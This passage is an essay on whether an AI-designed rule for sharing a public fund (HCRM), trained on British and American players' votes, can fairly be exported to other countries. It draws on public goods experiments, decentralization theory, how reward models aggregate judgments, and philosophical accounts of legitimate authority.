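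Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, tested a task in which trust doesn't matter. Participants added up sets of two-digit numbers, first for a fixed payment and then for either the same payment or a payment per correct answer. In some groups a majority chose the payment scheme, and in others the computer did. Participants who had chosen payment per answer solved no more problems than those who had it imposed on them. The same statistical method confirmed the advantage of choosing in the earlier data from Brown, so the method probably doesn't explain why no advantage appeared here. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei suggest that choosing may matter only where people's best action depends on what others do.

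If that is right, a vote should matter less under a rule like the one in the worked example, where giving everything pays best whatever the others do. Players who didn't yet understand the rule might still take a vote as a sign that others meant to contribute.

### An experiment in China

The students who voted on rules in Ertan and colleagues' experiment and in the 2010 study all attended one American university. In *Cooperation and Authoritarian Values*, Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2013) asked whether Chinese participants would also cooperate more under a rule they had voted for. They recruited 150 students in Beijing and 149 workers at a company in Hubei province to play a three-player public goods game. Each player had 10 coins, and every coin put into the shared fund paid half a coin to each player.

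The rule was a fine of 2 coins for anyone who did not contribute all 10. The fine was too small to make free riding unprofitable, since a player who contributed everything gave up 5 coins to avoid losing 2. Each participant played without the rule, with the rule imposed, and with a vote on it. The table shows average contributions as a share of the endowment.

| Participants | No rule | Rule imposed | Vote on the rule |
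|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29% | 45% | 37% |
| Workers | 64% | 74% | 63% |
| All | 47% | 60% | 50% |

In *Cooperation and authoritarian values* (2017), Vollan, Landmann and colleagues conclude that Chinese participants cooperate most when someone else sets the rule. The averages fit that conclusion, but the one for groups that voted on the rule includes the 63 percent that voted against the fine. When the fine was in force, contributions were about the same whether the group had chosen it (59 percent) or the experimenters had imposed it (60 percent). This still differs strikingly from an earlier experiment with a similar design, by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld, in which contributions were 64 percent under a chosen rule and 38 percent under an imposed one.

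Participants gave about 0.9 coins less when their group had voted down the fine than when nobody had offered it to them. People who had voted for the fine reacted most, giving 1.6 coins less when no one else in their group supported it. A town that votes down a rule like HCRM could end up with less cooperation than if it had never held the vote.

Participants' answers to a questionnaire help explain why the imposed rule did so well. The more a participant valued obedience to authority, the more they contributed under the imposed rule compared with the vote, by about one coin per standard deviation. Participants who valued obedience less than average contributed about the same in both cases. This is better evidence than a comparison of countries, because people who differed in this attitude took part in the same experiment in the same country.

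The setting may have encouraged obedience. The company's managers helped recruit the workers, who took part alongside their usual teams. A senior scientist who spoke Chinese was always in the room, and participants did not know that one of the experimenters was a foreigner. Vollan and colleagues therefore show that some people willingly follow a rule from an authority they recognize. The same people might react very differently to a rule from a foreign AI company.

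### What borrowed laws suggest

Countries that copy each other's laws face a similar problem on a much larger scale. In his 1993 Nobel lecture, which Vollan and colleagues quote, the economist Douglass North argued that an economy adopting another's formal rules will perform very differently from the original, because its informal norms and enforcement differ. In 1996, Hay, Shleifer and Vishny also stressed that laws should fit people's existing norms.

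This is a plausible account of why borrowed laws disappoint, but it is hard to test because no one assigns legal codes to countries at random. A country that borrows a law differs from the lender in wealth, courts and history as well as norms. Vollan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no strong empirical evidence that a formal rule's effects depend on people's values and norms, and they designed their experiment partly to provide some.

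Legal borrowing is also an imperfect guide to HCRM. A computer could enforce the rule identically in every country, so of North's two reasons only the difference in norms would still apply. But HCRM would be harder to borrow than a law in one respect, because a parliament can remove a clause that doesn't suit local conditions when it adopts a foreign statute, and a trained neural network has no separate clauses.

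### A test of whether the rule transfers

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment in several cities that differ in how much people punish the generous, such as Boston, Nottingham, Athens and Muscat. They should recruit both students and other adults in each city, so that they don't mistake a difference between students and online workers for a difference between countries.

The researchers would first collect play and votes in each population and use them to train a local rule by the method that produced HCRM. This would be expensive but feasible, since the later version of the method needed fewer than 2,000 participants. New players in every city would then try HCRM, their own local rule and a rule from one of the other cities, and vote among them. They should also vote on an equal split and on the liberal egalitarian rule, with both equal and unequal endowments.

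In another set of groups, the computer would override the vote at random, as in the 2010 experiment at Brown, to test whether choosing the rule changes how people behave under it. Members of some groups should also be able to punish each other after the fund pays out. If players in Athens used that option against generous contributors and players in Boston did not, HCRM would have moved antisocial punishment to a later stage without ending it. Before and after playing, participants would say what they expected others to give and which payouts they considered fair. Their answers would help distinguish dislike of the rule from mistaken beliefs about other people.

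The samples would have to be much larger than those in the sixteen cities, which averaged 70 students. Researchers would need about 800 voters in each population to distinguish a vote share of 57 percent in one from 50 percent in the other. In practice they would need more, because the four members of a group vote on the same games.

If HCRM won as many votes as the local rule and raised contributions as much in every city, the worry about its origins would largely disappear. If players in each city preferred their own rule to everyone else's, a single rule would be the wrong goal. The results could also be mixed. For example, HCRM might raise earnings in Muscat but still lose the vote there.

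## Would training one rule on everyone solve the problem?

A company that didn't want to export British and American preferences could train a single rule on players from every continent. This would fix one weakness of HCRM, because recordings from Athens, Muscat and Chengdu would give its virtual players more habits to learn from.

Better predictions would not make people agree, though. If people in one country want free riders to lose everything and people in another want to punish them lightly, a designer with a perfect model of both would still have to choose one rule, and people in at least one country would dislike it.

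### What a compromise costs

Suppose a rule simpler than HCRM gives nothing from the fund to players who contribute less than a threshold share, *t*, of their endowment. Each person has an ideal threshold, *x*, and loses (*t* − *x*)² under any other. A threshold 0.4 away from someone's ideal is therefore four times as bad for that person as one 0.2 away.

If the ideals in a population have an average of *m* and a variance of *v* (the average squared distance from *m*), the average loss per head is

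*v* + (*t* − *m*)²

The best threshold is the average ideal, which makes the second term zero. The first term remains as long as everyone lives under the same threshold.

The table applies this to pairs of populations. Each population has a variance of 0.04, so people's ideals typically lie about 0.2 from their population's average.

| Average ideals | Sizes | Best common threshold | Loss per head, common rule | Loss per head, separate rules |
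|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | Equal | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | Equal | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 90% and 10% | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

In the first row, the common threshold is 0.3 away from both averages, which adds 0.3², or 0.09, to everybody's expected loss. Separate rules remove that 0.09, which is more than two-thirds of the total. In the second row, they remove only a fifth. Separate rules remove the loss caused by differences between populations, but not the loss caused by disagreements within each one.

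In the third row, members of the large population lose 0.044 each on average, while members of the small one lose 0.33. The average loss across both populations is still lower than in the first row, so a developer who looked only at that average would think the common rule suited the third pair of populations better than the first.

Weighting the two populations equally, regardless of size, would move the threshold back to 0.5. Each member of the small population would then lose 0.13 instead of 0.33, but each member of the large one would also lose 0.13, and the overall loss would nearly double. A developer who recruits the same number of players from every country makes this choice, perhaps without noticing, because Iceland then counts for as much as India. Training on votes, as Koster and colleagues did, favors the larger population instead. If people vote for the threshold closer to their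 ideal, the median ideal wins, and when nine voters in ten come from one population, the median lies close to that population's preferred threshold.

The model assumes that ideals are fixed and that different people's losses can be compared. But people who learn that others are willing to contribute may change their minds about how strict a rule should be, which could bring the averages closer together or push them apart.

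### How much of the variation lies between countries?

It is hard to find an international survey that measures ideal thresholds, but several measure related attitudes. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports on the Global Preference Survey, which questioned about 80,000 people in representative samples from 76 countries. The survey includes a measure of negative reciprocity, the willingness to punish unfairness. People rated how willing they were to take revenge for very unjust treatment even if it left them worse off, to punish someone who treated them unfairly, and to punish someone who treated others unfairly.

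Differences between countries accounted for 7 percent of the variation in negative reciprocity, the lowest figure for any of the six traits in the survey. The highest was 13.5 percent, for patience, and the average was about 10 percent.

Countries do differ, however. Falk and colleagues compared every pair of countries and found that 79 percent of the pairs differed significantly in negative reciprocity, with the two most extreme countries at least one standard deviation apart. But individuals overlap a great deal even when countries are one standard deviation apart. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the less punitive country would be more punitive than a random person from the other almost one time in four.

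Dividing people into smaller groups helps only a little. Country, gender, age and self-rated math skill together explained 11 percent of the variation in negative reciprocity. Replacing country with region within each country raised this to 18 percent. Separate rules for each region and each kind of person would still leave more than four-fifths of the measured variation unaccounted for.

Some of that disagreement is noise, because the same person may give a different answer on another day. Noise inflates the spread within a country but largely cancels out in a national average. Falk and colleagues calculate that, under a very cautious assumption about the amount of noise, the share of variation between countries would be about three times as high, or 21 percent for negative reciprocity. They are confident that the share does not exceed 50 percent for any of the traits.

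If ideal thresholds varied in the same way, with a variance of 0.04 inside each country, national rules would reduce the average loss from 0.043 to 0.04. With the tripled share, they would reduce it from 0.051 to 0.04. Most of the loss would remain in both cases.

Research on broader values has found a similar result. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) analyzed three international surveys, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which country explained 2 to 12 percent of the variation between individuals, while *Cultures and Persons* (Smith and Bond, 2019) cites a range of 6 to 26 percent, depending on the value.

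The one exception Fischer and Schwartz found was conformity values, which looked like good candidates for something that the members of a society share and that sets them apart from other societies. This exception complicates the design of sanctions, because a sanction punishes people for falling short of what a group expects. In the Chinese experiment by Vollan and colleagues, participants who valued obedience more also responded better to an imposed rule.

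There are two reasons to think these percentages understate the problem. The first is that people can share a value and disagree about what it requires. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which Turks valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported equality between men and women less strongly. They also asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and the UK to describe situations where particular values matter, and found that typical examples differed between the countries. Similarly, everyone might agree that unfairness deserves punishment, while some think it unfair to give less than half and others think it unfair to make the neighbors look bad by giving more. The negative reciprocity questions don't measure what people consider unfair, which anyone setting a threshold has to decide.

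The second reason is that small differences between individuals can grow when people react to each other. In the sixteen-city experiment, students in Boston contributed about three times as much as those in Athens once they could punish each other. That gap is much wider than one would expect from surveys in which country explains a tenth of the variation. Smith and Bond defend national averages on related grounds, arguing that they are a poor guide to any one person but help predict other ways in which countries differ. The survey figures are therefore better evidence of how many people would dislike a common rule than of how well it would work in each place.

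### When a common rule is better

Economists have long studied a similar choice, between one level of a public service for a whole country and a different level in each district. The best-known result is Wallace Oates's 1972 decentralization theorem, which Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues quote in *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*. It assumes that providing the service centrally saves no money and that one district's service does not affect people in another. Under those conditions, giving each district the efficient level for its own residents is always at least as good as giving every district the same level, and usually better.

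The populations in the table, for example, could all choose the same threshold, so being free to choose different ones cannot make them worse off. The theorem is more useful for identifying when a common rule might do better, which is when one of the theorem's conditions fails.

The first condition fails if every extra rule costs money to design, test, explain and run. In the table's first row, separate rules are worth having only if they cost less than the equivalent of 0.09 per person, and in the second row the limit is 0.01. Training may be the smaller part of that cost, but the later version of HCRM's method needed more participants than many villages have residents.

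The second condition fails when populations deal with each other. Suppose two towns draw water from the same river. If the town upstream is lenient with people who waste water, the town downstream runs short, however strict its own rule is. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which common provision is better than separate provision when such effects on neighbors are strong, but worse when they are weak. In the extreme case, four people from four countries who pay into the same fund need one rule for dividing it, whatever each would have chosen at home.

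However, stronger effects on the neighbors can also favor separate rules. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that this can happen if districts spend more when they decide for themselves, because residents then benefit more from what their neighbors provide. Governments can also address these effects while keeping their rules separate. Agrawal and colleagues describe matching grants, in which a central government pays part of the cost of local services that also benefit outsiders. Similarly, the downstream town could pay the upstream town to be stricter.

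Rules that redistribute money raise a further problem if people can move. Oates (2002) argues in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* that helping the poor is mainly a job for central government, because a district that taxes the rich heavily may lose them and attract poorer residents. HCRM redistributes too, so the richest player would have good reason to join a group that pays in proportion to contributions. This is an argument for using one rule throughout a country, but it is weaker between Oman and the United States because moving between them is much harder.

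People can also reduce the disagreements that remain under national rules by moving. In 1956, the economist Charles Tiebout suggested that people would sort themselves into communities that offered what they wanted. The evidence Agrawal and colleagues review is mixed. People did move to areas where industrial pollution had fallen, but another study found that communities had become more alike over time, although sorting should have made them less alike. Sorting might work better online, where leaving a group is much easier than moving house.

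Perhaps one designer could give every population what it wants, for instance by including the players' location in the network's input or by training the network to adapt to how they behave in early rounds. Oates sees two obstacles to the equivalent approach in government. Central governments rarely know what each district wants, and voters press for equal treatment. An AI system that learns from play might reduce the first obstacle but would not reduce the second. Two players who made the same contribution from the same endowment would receive different amounts because they lived in different places, and both might reasonably object.

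Local control also has weaknesses. According to Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues, Oates assumed a government that wants to maximize its people's welfare, and the evidence on real governments is mixed. One study they cite found that most public services in Vietnam improved after the country abolished its district councils, while another linked stronger local government in Argentina to lower infant mortality. In their own data from 135 countries, education and health services did best where local governments were elected but national party leaders had power over the candidates. A rule trained in Athens would reflect the wishes of Athenians only if whoever ran the training had some reason to care about them.

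### How a reward model combines people's judgments

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train one model on the judgments of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a single score *r* regardless of who is judging, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The chance that someone chooses answer A over answer B follows the same formula as the virtual players' votes, with *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> in place of 1.4 times the difference in relative payouts.

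Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied cases where people's choices depend on "hidden context", which is information missing from the reward model's input, such as their home country. They proved that the model's scores then rank the answers as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, voters rank all the options, and an option gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

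If people compare every pair equally often, fitting the formula adjusts the scores until each option's average predicted win rate against the others matches its actual one. The option with the highest average win rate therefore gets the highest score, and the average win rate is the Borda count on a different scale.

Suppose 100 people choose between having no threshold, a threshold of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.6. Sixty come from a lenient population and prefer them in that order. The other 40 come from a stricter population that likes 0.3 best, then 0.6, then no threshold.

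| Rule | Wins against no threshold | Wins against 0.3 | Wins against 0.6 | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | – | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| Threshold of 0.3 | 40% | – | 100% | 140 |
| Threshold of 0.6 | 40% | 0% | – | 40 |

Having no threshold beats each of the other rules by 60 votes to 40, but the reward model gives the threshold of 0.3 the highest score. From its scores, the model predicts that 58 percent of people would choose the 0.3 threshold over none, when only 40 percent do. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same proportions would not correct this error.

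The Borda winner may still be the better choice. If everyone in the lenient population had an ideal of 0.1 and everyone in the strict one had an ideal of 0.4, the average loss would be 0.028 with the 0.3 threshold and 0.07 with no threshold. A majority vote would not measure how much the strict population dislikes having no threshold.

But the result depends on an option that nobody ranks first. Without the 0.6 threshold on the list, having no threshold would win by 60 votes to 40, and the reward model would also score it highest. Whoever decides which options people compare can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning and collective decisions, points out that language models make this harder to control. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce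 a vast range of answers, and that range changes as the developer collects more data and retrains the model.

Comparisons also record which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of information about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students from low-income families. Preference learning gives too little weight to the minority of students who care a lot about getting this information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 students gain 1 point each when an answer leaves the information out, and 10 students lose 20 points each. Leaving it out produces a total loss of 200 points and a total gain of 90, but it is preferred in 90 percent of the comparisons. A small population that loses 0.33 per head under a common threshold would be just as hard to detect in this kind of data.

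HCRM avoided part of this problem because each of its elections had only two candidates, and with two candidates a Borda count and a majority vote always pick the same winner. But if some voters cared mainly about their payouts and others about equality, its single voting formula blended them into a voter who may have resembled neither group.

Other designers have openly chosen how to combine people's judgments. *Deep mechanism design* describes projects that survey the people affected and combine their answers with an explicit voting rule, such as the Borda count. Researchers have used this approach to match charitable donations with recipients and to set priorities for kidney transplants. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of training on preferences contains a collective decision rule, so developers who don't choose one adopt one by default.

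A single reward model also has a limit that no voting rule can remove. In the example with three thresholds, the best possible ranking would correctly predict 73 percent of individual choices, and the ranking that the reward model learns would predict 67 percent. A model given each person's population would predict all of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose the less demanding remedy of estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The developer can then distinguish an answer that half the people love and half hate from one that everybody finds mediocre, and at least see that there is a disagreement to settle.

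Recording where people come from would help less in practice than in the example, where everyone in a population agrees. In the Global Preference Survey, country explained about a tenth of the variation in preferences, so a reward model given only a person's country would miss most of the differences between individuals.

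## When is it legitimate to export an institution?

Even if players in Muscat contributed and earned more under HCRM than under any rival rule, they could still ask who gave a company in London the right to decide how they share a fund. HCRM's designers don't claim that right. They want elected representatives to choose which AI-designed rules to adopt. A development agency or an online platform might be less careful with a rule that seemed to work.

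The argument against exporting the rule runs as follows:

1. DeepMind's system fitted HCRM to the choices of players in the UK and the USA.
2. Any authority that HCRM has over people comes from those choices.
3. People in Oman did not make those choices, and one population's choices cannot bind another.
4. Therefore HCRM has no authority over people in Oman, even if it would work well there.

The first premise is true but incomplete, because the researchers also chose the rival rules and decided that the majority should prevail. The premise proves little by itself. A pump designed for British farms may work well in Oman even if no Omanis helped design it. The origin of a sharing rule matters only if the rule's authority depends on that origin, as the second premise claims.

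The third premise is plausible, but nearly everyone in Britain and America is in the same position as the Omanis. Fewer than 5,000 people took part in the main experiments, and nobody had elected them to choose rules for anyone else. The argument therefore applies as much to using HCRM in Nottingham as to using it in Muscat. People in Muscat could also hold their own vote on HCRM, which would give it a new claim to authority there. So the argument shows at most that the votes of British and American players cannot replace a decision by the people who would live under the rule.

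The second premise is the most doubtful. Critics can argue that votes in a game create no authority, even over the people who cast them, or that authority does not depend on votes at all.

### Is a vote in a game democracy?

HCRM's designers called their method Democratic AI. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the name in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*. They describe the method as "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning" and argue that democracy involves much more than finding the policy most people prefer.

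They use several theories of democracy to show what HCRM lacks. Joseph Schumpeter thought that the people's main role was to choose leaders in competitive elections, which gives leaders a reason to govern well. HCRM's players could not vote anyone out of office. Robert Dahl emphasized the organizations through which people press their interests, but the players were anonymous strangers. Jürgen Habermas argues that citizens should try to persuade each other, and may change their minds as they do. HCRM's training counted the preferences people already had. Chantal Mouffe sees politics as a struggle over power and identity, in which some conflicts cannot or should not be resolved. A system that turns all votes into one score has no place for them.

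Sætra and colleagues worry that the label "Democratic AI" will lead people to mistake majority voting for the whole of democracy. They also warn that companies with the data, computing power and expertise could gain so much power that "oligarchic" would be a better word for the result. They don't discuss exporting rules, but such power is a greater worry abroad, because people in Muscat, unlike British voters, can't use their votes to press the British government to regulate a company in London.

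The objection is decisive against treating votes in a game as a mandate, but much weaker against treating them as evidence. People also mark a preference in a referendum on a tax, and the campaign, the parties and the law around it make it democratic. HCRM could enter the same kind of process as one proposal among others.

*Deep mechanism design*, the later review by HCRM's designers and others, cites this objection when it concedes that votes alone offer "only a limited version of democracy". It suggests choosing participants more carefully, using better voting rules and selecting representatives by an unbiased lottery. It also suggests that language models could help people reach agreement through discussion. These changes could make votes reflect a population's wishes more accurately, but they would not make one population's votes binding on another.

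The review also links legitimacy to transparency, since people are more likely to accept a policy they can understand. This is partly why HCRM's designers gave it no memory. The review concludes by asking researchers to work responsibly so that people consider the resulting policies legitimate. But people can consider a policy legitimate even if nobody had the right to impose it. HCRM's players accepted their referee without knowing that an AI system had designed it, so their acceptance is little evidence that anyone had the right to put it in charge.

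### Authority without consent

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, thought that authority rarely depends on consent. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) describes his theory as the most prominent account of legitimate authority. Its central idea is that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgment would. For example, drivers get home more safely by obeying a traffic officer than by deciding for themselves who should go first, whether or not they chose the officer.

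If Raz is right, the second premise is false. HCRM could have authority in Muscat even if nobody there had voted for it, as long as people there did better under it by their own standards. Strictly speaking, the authority would belong to whoever made people accept HCRM's payouts, because the rule doesn't require anyone to contribute.

Raz's other conditions are less favorable to exporters. Some decisions are worth making for oneself, even if somebody else would make them better. Choosing a spouse is one example. Deciding how a village shares its harvest may be another, but Raz was concerned with individuals' control over their own lives. Extending his idea to a village requires a further argument, because some villagers may care much less than others about deciding for themselves.

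An authority must also base its decisions on the reasons that apply to the people it governs. HCRM's training took account only of what British and American players wanted. Some of their reasons, such as wanting to earn more, surely apply in Muscat too, but nobody checked. So even under a theory that gives consent almost no role, a designer can't simply apply a rule built around one population's reasons to another population. Under this theory, a local council could address the problem by weighing the reasons of people in Muscat before adopting HCRM, without necessarily holding a vote.

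Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby interprets this to mean that a reasonable amount of inquiry would have to confirm its legitimacy. Without a trial of HCRM outside the UK and the USA, no inquiry could yet confirm that it serves people in Muscat.

Kirby argues that this requirement conflicts with another of Raz's views, that governments may promote what is truly good for people. If Raz gave up the requirement, a rule could bind people who had no way to tell that it served them, and exporting rules would be much easier to justify.

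Critics think Raz's theory overlooks what is special about democracy. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the theory's central test doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the theory cannot explain why people might have a duty to follow a democratic decision for reasons other than its good results. For example, two villages might use the same sharing rule and do equally well under it, though one adopted the rule at an open meeting and the other received it from a foreign company. If only the second village has grounds for complaint, legitimacy depends on more than good results.

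Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, explain what that village could complain about. They argue that a fair process treats people as equals by giving them a chance to be heard and taking their needs seriously, and that without such a process some people dominate others, even if the outcome is good. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that justice includes taking part in decisions about the conditions in which one acts.

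They also cite an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Participants saw the algorithm as fairer when they could discuss and change its division, but not when they were given an explanation of how it worked. Even when they could change the division, 80 percent of the groups left it as it was. Perhaps participants valued having a say, but Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may instead have tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm's division was the best available. Either way, the experiment measured whether people felt the process was fair, which is evidence about legitimacy but doesn't settle it.

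### Laws that suit a people

The argument against export is compatible with HCRM working well in Oman. Montesquieu would have doubted that it could. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he argued that a nation's laws should fit its people so closely that they would rarely suit another nation. Laws should take account of the climate and soil, how people make a living, their religion, wealth and trade, and their manners and customs.

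The sixteen-city experiment gives this view some support, since the same punishment rule raised contributions in Boston but not in Athens. But Montesquieu was describing whole legal systems, and a rule for sharing one fund depends on far fewer local conditions. He also believed that relations of justice existed before any laws, just as the radii of a circle are equal before anybody draws it. He thought each nation's laws should apply human reason, which is common to everyone, to that nation's circumstances.

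Montesquieu also wrote that in a democracy, rules about who votes, how and on what are as important as knowing who the king is in a monarchy. He repeated an ancient report that Athens put to death any stranger who interfered in the people's assembly, because such a man was usurping their power. A company that sets the rule for sharing a town's fund without asking the town usurps the town's power in a similar way.

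In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill rejected the idea that people can only live under institutions that grew up among them. He also criticized thinkers who treat a constitution like a steam plow. They decide what government is for, work out the best design and then persuade everyone else to adopt it. Using a computer to find the sharing rule that wins the most votes is similar, except that the designers ask people what they want before finishing the design.

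Mill thought that an institution could succeed among a people under three conditions. They must accept it, or at least not resist so strongly that nobody can establish it. They must be willing and able to preserve it. They must also do what it requires of them, which can include refraining from some actions.

People might accept HCRM by voting for it, or merely by putting up with it. To preserve it, they would have to defend the fund from officials who wanted to divert it. Part of their role would be to leave penalties to the rule. Mill gives the example of people too proud or passionate to give up private conflict and let the law avenge their wrongs. A villager who lost a share under HCRM and then damaged a generous neighbor's fence would be failing in the same way on a smaller scale.

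Habits that suit an institution make all this easier, but Mill did not think them essential, because people can learn to do new things. So HCRM would not necessarily fail in Muscat just because players there punished generous ones. Mill also thought that arguing for an institution helps prepare people for it, so an advocate of HCRM in Muscat could reasonably try to change people's minds before a vote.

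However, Mill's conditions concern whether an institution can last and serve its purpose, and do not settle who has the right to introduce it. A population that hated a rule but was too weak to resist it would still meet the first condition.

### Colonial patterns in AI

Mill's own conclusions show how dangerous this gap can be. He turned a test of whether an institution would work into an argument that some people should rule others. In a later chapter, he wrote that rule by foreigners from "a superior people" often brings great benefits, because it carries a people quickly through several stages of progress. He also thought that people who could not give up private vengeance needed a largely despotic government. Mill had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

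Someone could misuse the sixteen-city results in the same way, by concluding that the cities with the most antisocial punishment need firm rule from outside. The results would not justify this even if they represented whole societies, because evidence that a group cooperates badly doesn't show who should govern it.

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) look for patterns of this kind in AI, using the idea of coloniality, the survival of colonial power relations after the colonies have gone. They want AI researchers to pay most attention to vulnerable people, who bear the worst effects of new technology, and they recommend three tactics. Researchers should criticize their own assumptions as part of their technical work. Those who usually teach should learn from those they usually teach ("reverse tutelage"). People should renew the emotional and political ties that let communities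 act together.

Researchers who took this advice would ask how people in Muscat already share water, labor or money, and whether they think their arrangements need replacing, before asking how HCRM performs there. The researchers might discover a better rule than their own, or learn that a public goods game leaves out what matters most to the people there.

The colonial comparison fits HCRM only in part. Colonial powers took land, labor and goods, whereas HCRM's designers took nothing from Oman and collected no data there. The complaint would be that they left Omanis out. Training the rule on players from every continent would answer that complaint, but people in Muscat might then object that they supplied their choices for a small payment while a foreign company controlled the rule and decided when to change it.

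One objection to the critique is that it can make very different relationships look alike. A free offer to a town that can easily refuse has little in common with conquest. How far the comparison holds depends much more on the consequences of refusing than on the designers' nationality.

Another objection is that an institution's foreign origin is a poor guide to its value. India kept parliamentary government after it became independent from Britain, and Indians have made it their own. Withholding a useful rule from people because it came from the West would also be condescending, since it assumes they can't judge and adapt it for themselves. Reverse tutelage partly answers this objection, because it calls for learning in a neglected direction and doesn't require anyone to stop sharing ideas. But a laboratory would still have to decide whom in Muscat to learn from, and people there will disagree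 too.

### The case for universal standards

Universalists think some standards apply to everyone, whatever their society accepts. The French philosopher Condorcet took this view in notes published with Destutt de Tracy's *A Commentary and Review of Montesquieu's "Spirit of Laws"*. Montesquieu had asked what spirit should guide a legislator, and Condorcet replied that it should be justice. He thought a good law must be good for everyone, as a true statement is true for everyone.

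Some practices clearly deserve no deference. Slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly all free people accepted it, and outsiders were right to condemn it. Punishing people for being generous also looks hard to defend. Even Montesquieu, who wanted laws to vary widely between societies, thought that anyone who receives a benefit ought to be grateful, and that this duty existed before any law.

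But losing a few tokens in a laboratory is not a serious wrong, and the behavior may not reflect a shared norm, since mistaken expectations can also produce it. The universal principle would also have to be a broad one, perhaps that nobody should suffer for contributing more than others. An equal split satisfies this principle if players cannot punish each other, and so does payment in proportion to contributions. The principle therefore doesn't particularly support HCRM, whose threshold is near half of a player's endowment. A universalist can condemn antisocial punishment everywhere and still think each town should choose its own sharing rule.

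A better universalist argument begins with the people who suffer under a practice, because they belong to the culture too. In the sixteen-city experiment, about a third of the students in Athens and 22 percent of those in Muscat never punished anyone who had contributed as much as they had or more. Anyone who rejects HCRM in the name of Athenian culture has to explain why the punishers represent that culture better than these students do. Respecting a culture cannot mean respecting only its majority or its most vocal members. This is a reason to ask the victims what they want, and they may prefer their own remedy to a foreign rule.

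Asking people whether they want an institution may not be enough to make exporting it legitimate, because people's preferences adapt to bad conditions. If neighbors have always punished generosity, that practice may damage a villager's own wish to be generous, and the villager may then sincerely vote against a rule that rewards it.

People's preferences adapt to local conditions. This is a problem for any view that relies on consent, but it can also become an excuse to ignore every refusal. British and American preferences have adapted too, and nobody discounted the votes of HCRM's players for that reason. A fairer response is to let people try the alternatives and then ask them again. Many of the American students who voted on punishment rules were reluctant at first and changed their minds after seeing how other groups had fared.

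Finally, people in power often appeal to "our culture" when a change would threaten them. An official who controls a village fund might call HCRM foreign because it would end the official's control over who gets paid. A secret ballot would help show whether the villagers agreed with the official. The exporter deserves the same suspicion, since a company that says "people want this rule" may profit from it.

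These arguments weaken the claims of anyone who speaks for a whole culture without asking its members, but they don't give that person's authority to a foreign designer.

### Where should toleration end?

In his theory of the Law of Peoples, the American philosopher John Rawls tried to draw a line between practices that outsiders must tolerate and those they may act against. He argued that liberal societies should treat nonliberal societies as equals if they are "decent". A decent society respects basic human rights and doesn't attack other societies. It consults its members through the groups they belong to, even if it doesn't give them equal votes, and its officials sincerely believe that the law serves the common good.

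Rawls's short list of human rights includes the rights to life and personal property, freedom from slavery, some freedom of conscience, and equal treatment of similar cases under the law. It leaves out the right to vote in democratic elections and full freedom of expression. Rawls did not consider decent societies fully just, but he thought denying them respect would cause bitterness, and that they were more likely to reform if others treated them as equals.

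Tan (1998), in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, argues that this is too generous. Rawls compared nonliberal societies with the nonliberal views that a liberal society tolerates among its own citizens, and Tan thinks the comparison ignores important differences. One difference is that a citizen with nonliberal views lives under laws that protect everyone else, whereas a nonliberal government makes the laws. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* defends Rawls by arguing that a state can use its power to limit differences among its people without oppressing them. Anyone persuaded by Tan will give less weight to a government's claim to speak for its people.

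This dispute matters less for sharing rules than it might seem. A town doesn't violate anyone's basic rights just by dividing a fund equally or letting its members fine each other. Even a critic who wants a much longer list of rights than Rawls's would struggle to find a right that requires HCRM.

### Offering, attaching conditions and imposing

The legitimacy of exporting a rule depends heavily on how the exporter does it. Suppose a village needs a new water pump, and a foreign foundation wants the villagers to share the running costs and benefits under HCRM. If the foundation explains the rule and pays for the pump whatever the villagers decide, it is only offering the rule. If it pays only when they adopt the rule, it is making aid conditional. If it persuades the national government to require the rule, it is imposing it.

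None of the writers discussed here considered this case, so the table applies their principles to it.

| View | Offering the rule | Making aid or access conditional on it | Imposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority requires consent | Allowed | Allowed only if people can afford to refuse | Not allowed |
| Montesquieu | Allowed, though the rule will probably need changes | Unwise, because the rule may not fit | Not allowed where the people govern themselves |
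| Mill | Allowed, and advocates should argue for it | Allowed if people can and will make it work | Sometimes allowed, even to foreign rulers |
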